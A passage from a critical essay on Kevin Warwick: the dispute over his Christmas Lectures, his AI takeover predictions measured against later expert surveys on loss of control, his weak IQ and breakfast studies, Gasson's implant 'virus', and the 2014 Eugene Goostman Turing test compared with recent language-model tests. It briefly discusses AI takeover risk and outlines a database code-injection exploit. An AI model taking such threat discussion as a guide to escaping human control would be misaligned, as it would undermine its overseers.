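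Colton mainly objected that Warwick was "often presented as an AI expert" although his opinions were "in many respects far removed from the majority view in AI". He argued that Warwick was therefore "not a spokesman for our subject", and that giving him influence through the lectures was "a danger to the public perception of science". Colton denied wanting to silence Warwick. He wanted a reasoned debate in place of "a series of tantalising stories", and the society was organising a conference on emotion, creativity, consciousness and society. He also counted the television interviewer Jeremy Paxman as an ally, although the remark he quoted, that Warwick was "either a visionary or a publicity-mad lunatic", does not settle which he was.

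Colton wrote that, to discourage people like Warwick, the society's researchers refrained from predicting the long-term future of AI and worked on tasks such as proving theorems and harmonising melodies. This policy is respectable but fits poorly with the rest of the article, because if the researchers said nothing about the long term, the public could not learn what the majority view was, and Warwick could speak on the subject unopposed. Colton also cited no poll of AI researchers.

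The society also objected before it had heard all the lectures. Warwick had given the first one the week before the article appeared, but Colton did not discuss it. Colton even conceded that Warwick probably would not tell the children they would be slaves of the robots in their fifties. He objected to the choice of Warwick as lecturer because of what Warwick had said elsewhere.

A news story in the same paper, Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000), reported that the committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the Royal Institution describing Warwick as an AI expert, but rejected the idea. It was still considering a "robots won't rule" conference. The story made the committee's statement sound harsher than Colton's article did, because it quoted the description of Warwick's opinions as "so far removed" from the majority view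 but left out the qualification "in many respects".

The Royal Institution had received 28 complaints. Alan Winter, its director of operations, said some of them looked "remarkably similar", which suggests an organised campaign, though he named no organiser. He called Warwick a respected academic and a good communicator, and said that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". He added that the lectures were meant to make young people enthusiastic about science and were "not a showcase for Kevin Warwick's research".

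Winter's defence is effective against anyone who thought Warwick's research was too weak for the honour, but less so against the SSAISB. If the lectures did not depend on his research, the Royal Institution could have introduced him as a cyberneticist and a good speaker, which would have removed much of the society's complaint.

The best evidence about the lectures themselves is a letter to Times Higher Education from Ralph Rayner, who worked for a company in Swindon and took his youngest son to all of them. He called them "balanced and thought-provoking" and thought it sad that academic scientists always seemed to criticise any scientist who reached a wide audience. He also denied that the lectures were "sensationalist", a word he attributed to the SSAISB but which Colton had not used. One parent's approval does not establish that the lectures were accurate, but the society gave no example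 of anything misleading in them.

### Warwick's defence of publicity

Warwick never pretended to dislike attention. Swain, who met him in 1998, wrote that he "clearly loves the publicity". Warwick also had reasons, some better than others, for thinking publicity was good for science.

Warwick said that he spoke only for himself. This is true of the 1997 article, where he presents the takeover as his own belief, and Colton agreed that such predictions were individual opinions. But a reader who saw "professor" under an article about intelligent machines would naturally assume that the writer's colleagues thought something similar. Warwick could have prevented this by mentioning that many of them did not, but he left them out of the article.

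Warwick replied to the SSAISB that the Christmas Lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". He was good at this. *Reading University Cybernetics*, a parliamentary motion (Griffiths, 2005), congratulated him on a course with 300 applications for 100 places, while applications for science subjects were falling nationally. Entry grades had risen from Cs and Ds to Bs in ten years. The motion called on other scientists to learn from him how to make a subject interesting. It had little political weight, since only eight MPs signed it and its proposer, Jane Griffiths, represented Reading East. The figures are more impressive, but they don't show how much was due to Warwick's fame and how much to a course on which every student built a robot.

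The university also used his public work in its submission to the REF, the official assessment of British university research. The submission, *Interfacing brains with machines*, included "public engagement" in its title alongside the possible benefits to health. But none of this answers the charge that he misled people, since a lecturer can excite children without exaggerating.

*Slaves of the machines* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of Warwick's book *QI*, said that he hyped up his claims, which had "done him no favours among more cautious academic colleagues", but that he had also done a lot to explain science to the public. The reviewer had a connection to him, having edited a book to which he contributed.

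His argument that publicity brought in funding is more awkward, because his critics had been saying much the same for years as an accusation. According to *merging man and machine*, apparently the 2002 Newsweek profile that Techdirt complained about, he had corporate backers in mind. He told the magazine that if you do something that interests people, "then the media are going to get interested". Salon (1999) quoted the Glasgow Herald's description of him as a "publicity-hungry scientist" on "the funding stump".

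Publicity probably did help with sponsors, who like to see their names in the papers, but sponsors were not his only source of money. DW's *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002) reported that the British and European governments were underwriting the implant project. Even if the publicity was necessary, it gave him a reason to announce exciting things before he had done them. His critics were worried about exactly that, so his defence partly supports their case.

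Finally, he thought science should be fun. In 2019 he told Archives of IT that the hospital had offered him a horrible-looking piece of white plastic to hold the electronics for his second implant, so he had a digital artist in north London make a science-fiction gauntlet instead. This seems harmless, because the gauntlet's appearance does not change what the electrodes record. He also compared scientists to "mini science fiction writers", who imagine that something is possible and then do the experiments to prove it. With the takeover, he gave the public the imagined possibility without the experiments to prove it.

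The same interview casts some doubt on his claim that his "publicity machine" was his teenage daughter and a photocopier. Before the 1998 operation, his group argued about who should have the chip. Somebody suggested a female research assistant whom Warwick described as "quite attractive", and he mentioned the media when explaining the suggestion. He decided to have it himself because the glass was brittle and the operation might go wrong. So the group was already thinking about media coverage before the operation. Still, the amount of coverage may well have surprised him, as he said. He had hoped for interest in another project of the time, in which a computer helped to mix a pop song, but hardly anyone had cared.

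### A minority view, or a wrong one?

Colton said that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions. He was probably right that most did not expect an imminent takeover, since a committee of the country's largest AI society would have had a fair idea of what its members thought. But it is less clear than he suggested how far they disagreed with Warwick beyond that. A year earlier, Andrew had expected most people in AI and computing to be "generally sympathetic" to Warwick's approach, though he himself rejected the idea that a takeover was close. Quite possibly, many researchers thought machines might become dangerous one day and still found Warwick embarrassing.

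Opinion has since moved a long way towards him. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in AI, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, is a better guide to the field because it surveyed 2,778 published researchers in late 2023. In one version of its question about extinction risk, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that humans would fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or permanent disempowerment.

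A 10% chance is far from Warwick's "life of slavery", so most of the field still had not accepted his stronger prediction. But it is much too high to dismiss the subject as astrology. Warwick was right that loss of control deserved serious public discussion, and the SSAISB's policy of saying nothing about the long term looks like a mistake.

Researchers changed their minds largely because of systems that did not exist in 1997, above all large language models, so their change of mind does not strengthen the evidence Warwick had then. His main evidence was the Seven Dwarves, robots that could avoid obstacles, find a charging point and learn in simple ways. Andrew thought they gave "some feeling" for how machines might evolve, and that building real robots could teach things that simulations missed. But he also noted the enormous gulf between them and anything that could threaten people, which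 Warwick acknowledged in the book. The weak 50-year forecast has already come true, but the shorter forecasts, of robots as intelligent as humans within ten or 15 years, were wrong.

The parts of his argument that have lasted best did not depend on his robots' abilities. Military competition gives countries a reason to hand decisions to machines, and people come to rely on networks they cannot easily switch off. One of his failures was also instructive. His students built a robot, Rogerr, to run a half-marathon by following an infrared transmitter on Warwick's waist, but it picked up infrared from the sun instead, went off course and crashed at the side of the road. Warwick told Archives of IT that it was doing what they had designed it to do, but not what they really wanted. In the same interview he said that a fairly simple military machine could be dangerous if it learned to treat friends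 as enemies. This claim is narrower than the one in *March of the Machines* and easier to defend, because the machine would not have to be more intelligent than people.

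## Did his press releases claim more than the results showed?

Warwick and his university announced the results of finished studies. Readers can compare those announcements with what the researchers did, whereas nobody could check his predictions about machines until decades later.

### Television, bacon and IQ

In August 2000 newspapers reported Warwick's claim that watching television could raise a person's IQ, and that classical music, orange juice and talking to friends lowered it. His book about intelligence, *QI* (Warwick, 2000), was published on 24 August. *QI* was deeply critical of IQ tests, and one chapter used research on Reading students to show how to improve a score. According to the Times Higher Education review, watching the chat show Richard and Judy beforehand was more likely to help than reading or attempting The Times crossword.

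Warwick presented what seem to be the same results to a conference of personnel managers in April 2004, and they made news again. Akbar (2004), in *TV 'better for brain power than a book'*, reported that Warwick had tested 200 students. Watching half an hour of Richard and Judy raised scores by an average of five points, and a cup of coffee raised them by three. An episode of Friends helped women but made men do worse.

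Akbar's report mentions 12 activities, foods and drinks. If Warwick divided the students evenly among them, each group had about 17 people. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in the general population, so two groups of that size would differ by five points or more about a third of the time by chance. Comparing men with women makes the groups smaller still. If every student instead tried all 12, each took a dozen IQ tests, and people tend to improve with practice.

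A real five-point rise after a chat show would be good evidence for the book's argument against IQ tests, but it would not show that television makes anyone more intelligent. Warwick said in 2004 that the results concerned short-term abilities, but he also said that people who swot before an exam would be better off watching something light. An IQ test gave him no grounds for that advice, because an exam tests the knowledge that swotting provides. The Register called the study "a complete farce" without explaining what was wrong with it.

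The site was more specific about the October 2001 breakfast study of 50 children in five groups. According to The Register's *Captain Cyborg becomes nutritionist and mind-reader in one day*, four groups each ate the same breakfast every day for a month: bacon sandwiches, egg on toast, cornflakes, or toast with orange juice. The fifth group ate their usual breakfast. Warwick compared how much the children's scores changed between tests at the start, halfway through and at the end. Toast and orange juice came first, followed by bacon, cereal and eggs. The Daily Mail's headline was "Bacon, the brain food".

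With ten children in a group, one child who slept badly before the last test can change the ranking of the breakfasts. One breakfast was bound to come first even if none had any effect, and children of eight and 11 may improve at different rates. Warwick's explanation did not fit his results. He credited the protein in bacon combined with the vitamins in fruit juice, but no group had been assigned both. Eggs, which are high in protein, came last of the four. Orange juice, now part of the winning breakfast, had lowered scores in the television study.

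Warwick said he believed this was the first scientific test of which breakfast foods boost intelligence. A later review, described in the British magazine The Psychologist, found an advantage in eating breakfast but little effect from the choice of food.

The same week, Warwick told the Daily Telegraph that a stage mind-reader might be picking up radio waves. He said identical twins answer questions differently when they are close together than when they are far apart, but The Register could not tell when he had done any experiments with twins.

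### The "first human infected with a computer virus"

In May 2010 the University of Reading announced that one of its scientists, Mark Gasson, had become the first human being infected by a computer virus. Gasson was a member of Warwick's group and had worked on the 2002 implant. Techdirt later counted the story against Warwick because it came from his lab, but the experiment was Gasson's, and he carried it out on his own hand.

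Gasson's chip was a newer version of the one Warwick had carried in 1998, with a small memory that a computer could write to. Gasson (2010), in *Human Enhancement*, explained that the building's computer copied a user's profile from the chip into its database. He replaced his profile with malicious code, which the database ran as a command. The code could spread itself, as a virus must, because the command copied it into every other user's record, and the system could then write it to their chips and cards.

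Security experts were unimpressed. Cluley, in *Scaremongering scientist claims to have infected himself with computer virus*, called the work "shonky research" and said it made no difference whether the chip was under the skin or stitched into a jacket. He told Silicon UK (*Chip Implant Virus Research Debunked*) that the code could run only if the device reading it had a serious security hole. WeLiveSecurity's *viral implants not what you think* (2010) described the infection as malware bytes stored in a chip's memory. Gasson's own paper supports Cluley's point about the jacket, because it cites researchers in Amsterdam who had infected a database from a sticky label in 2006.

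Gasson had a reason for using his own hand. He told Schaffhauser (2010), in *How Secure Is Your Smart Implant?*, that people come to feel an implant is part of them, and that having it infected was "a horribly violating experience", which nobody could learn from a bench test. This was the experience of one person, who had arranged his own infection. He blamed journalists for suggesting that the virus could jump into a pacemaker, which he had never claimed. But the university's announcement, which Nanowerk reprinted as *Could humans be infected by computer viruses?* (2010), had mentioned pacemakers. The "first human" claim appeared in his paper too, and it is true only if the chip counts as part of him.

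### The Turing test announcement

The 2014 Turing test announcement was much bigger news, and this time Warwick was directly responsible. On 7 June, the 60th anniversary of Alan Turing's death, he and his former research student Huma Shah ran a chatbot contest at the Royal Society in London. Warwick declared in the University of Reading's press release the next day, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that "Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time on Saturday". The winning chatbot, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine.

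The test had 30 judges and five programs. Each judge had five sessions of five minutes, and in each session typed messages to a hidden person and a program at the same time. That made 300 conversations, the figure the university gave, but half were with people and only 30 were with Eugene. Judges also had to split each five minutes between the two partners. Luke Hunsberger, a computer scientist and one of the judges, estimated that with the delays in the system a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each. Eugene fooled 33% of the judges, and the university put the pass mark at more than 30%.

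Turing had set no such mark. In 1950 he described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. He then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, judges compare a machine with a person, and the machine passes if they cannot reliably tell the two apart.

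The 30% comes from a forecast in the same paper. Turing thought that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The Register quoted the forecast in its report on the announcement and guessed that the pass mark came from it. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing there, objected that Turing was predicting how well machines would do by 2000, not saying what would count as success. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who has written a book on the test, agreed and added that the forecast described a much easier task than the test itself.

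In *How the Turing Test was passed…and why it matters*, published in the Independent, Warwick (2014) replied that Turing himself had set the five-minute limit. Turing did set it in his forecast, and the university would have had a much better case if it had announced that a program had fulfilled that forecast fourteen years late. But Warwick also attributed to Turing the view that a machine "indistinguishable from a human" could be said to be thinking. Eugene failed by that standard, since Warwick admitted that two thirds of the judges had not been fooled.

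### One judge

Even confirming Turing's forecast would have required better evidence. The university's pass mark was more than 30% of the 30 judges, which meant at least ten, and Eugene fooled exactly ten. If it had fooled nine, it would have missed that mark but still met Turing's wording, which allows 70% of judges to be right.

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of long-run success rates that fit such a result, runs from about 19% to 51%. So the contest could not distinguish a program that fools a fifth of judges from one that fools half. Having five entrants made a lucky pass more likely. If each program would fool only 20% of judges in the long run, and their results were independent, there would still be about a 27% chance that one or more would fool at least ten of 30 judges.

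It is also unclear whether all ten judges thought Eugene was human. Reading had said that Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, but in October 2014 Coventry University (2014), by then Warwick's employer, described the 33% as judges who were "either unsure or classified it as a human". Warwick's later account is closer to Coventry's. He told Archives of IT in 2019 that a machine passes if 30% of interrogators "can't tell that it's a machine".

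Neither university said how many of the ten judges were unsure. If even one was, Eugene convinced at most nine, or no more than 30%. Counting unsure judges is reasonable under Turing's forecast, because they did not make the right identification, but it does not fit the claim that Eugene convinced them.

### A boy from Ukraine

Shanahan thought the designers had bent the rules by choosing a character whose age and nationality excused his limited conversation. One of them, Vladimir Veselov, said in the university's release that the boy could claim to know anything, but that his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the chatbot, Eugene, whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and it answered that it could not choose right now. It also told him that a camel had somewhere between two and four legs, and later gave the same answer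 for an ant.

Warwick replied that nobody had told the judges they might be talking to a teenager, and that Turing never required a machine to pose as an adult. In 2019 he went further, saying Turing had thought it better for the machine to play a particular character. A persona is a fair tactic because the game is about pretending, but the easier a character makes it to excuse bad answers, the weaker a pass is as evidence of the program's ability to converse.

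Shanahan's other objection was that Eugene was not the first even by the organisers' standard, because a chatbot called PARRY had fooled 48% of psychiatrists in 1972. Techdirt added Cleverbot, which had reportedly convinced 59% of its judges three years before Eugene. Warwick had anticipated this objection in the release, saying that other contests had restricted the conversation and his had not. That is a fair answer about PARRY, which only had to pass for a patient with schizophrenia. It less clearly answers the point about Cleverbot, which was built to chat about anything, though Cleverbot's score proves little because it came from a different kind of test.

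The release originally called Eugene a "supercomputer". Shanahan pointed out that it was a chatbot, which could just scan for keywords and pull stock replies from a database. The university later changed the word to "computer programme" and noted the correction at the foot of the page, but it did not correct the claim that Eugene had passed the Turing test.

Warwick also stressed that the result was independently verified. The adjudicator was John Barnden of the University of Birmingham, whom the release described as a former head of the "British AI Society". This was apparently the society that had objected to Warwick's Christmas Lectures, so Barnden was not an obvious ally. An adjudicator can ensure that the organisers run the contest properly and count the verdicts correctly, but this does not make 30% the right pass mark.

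### What Warwick and Shah said later

Warwick began to qualify the claim within days. The release had quoted him as saying that the milestone would "go down in history as one of the most exciting", but on 11 June he wrote in the Independent that "we should not overstate the results". His better argument there was about crime, and it holds whether or not Eugene passed the test. A phishing email, which tricks people into giving away money or passwords, needs to work on only a tiny fraction of recipients, so a program that fools a third of people for a few minutes could be dangerous.

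Cambridge University Press later published questions and answers about Warwick and Shah's book on the test. One of the two said that machines had not passed it "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged", and that the 2014 result could be called a first challenge overcome only on one reading of a single statement by Turing, "ignoring what he said before and after". Shanahan and Shieber had said much the same. The publisher did not say who was answering, and it may not have been Warwick, because in 2019 he still told Archives of IT that "to me it's passed", though "just about". He also gave a warning that the university's release had not included, that passing did not mean human-level intelligence, which would take a much harder test to show.

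### Language models take the test

Programs have since done far better than Eugene. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the same basic format, in which an interrogator splits five minutes between a person and a machine. They had 284 participants, analysed 1,023 games and registered their hypotheses in advance. Interrogators had to pick one partner as the human, with no "unsure" option, so guessing would give a machine 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to act like an introverted young person who used slang, was chosen over the real person in 73% of its games.

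In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) called claims that language models have passed the test "premature". They followed Turing's instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. However, they tested GPT-4, and a later version of that model, GPT-4o, also did badly in Jones and Bergen's experiment.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test in Finnish, by a criterion the researchers had set in advance. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The test was nearly as small as Reading's, so it is weak evidence that judges do no better than chance. But the researchers reported the undecided verdicts separately, which neither Reading nor Coventry did. Counting them as wrong would have raised the model's score from 44% to 53%.

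| Test | Program | Taken for human | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading, 2014 | Eugene Goostman | 33%, perhaps including "unsure" | 30 |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 23% | 133 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | 141 |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% | 123 |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% | 247 |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 254 |
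| *Cultural Competence in Context* | A language model, in Finnish | 44%, plus 8% undecided | 36 |

These results support Warwick on one point, that Eugene's persona did not by itself disqualify it. The models also needed a persona to do well, and Jones and Bergen did not treat this as cheating. But GPT-4.5's persona, unlike Eugene's, did not have poor English or a child's ignorance to excuse its mistakes.

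Jones and Bergen's results count against Warwick on the 30% pass mark. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 both beat 30% comfortably, yet Jones and Bergen did not count either as a robust pass, because undergraduates could tell them from people. They also wrote that no earlier system had succeeded, which rules out Eugene. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. It won 23% of its games overall and 27% among participants recruited online. The two contests are only roughly comparable, but Eugene received only 30 verdicts, so the gap between its 33% and ELIZA's score could easily be due to chance.
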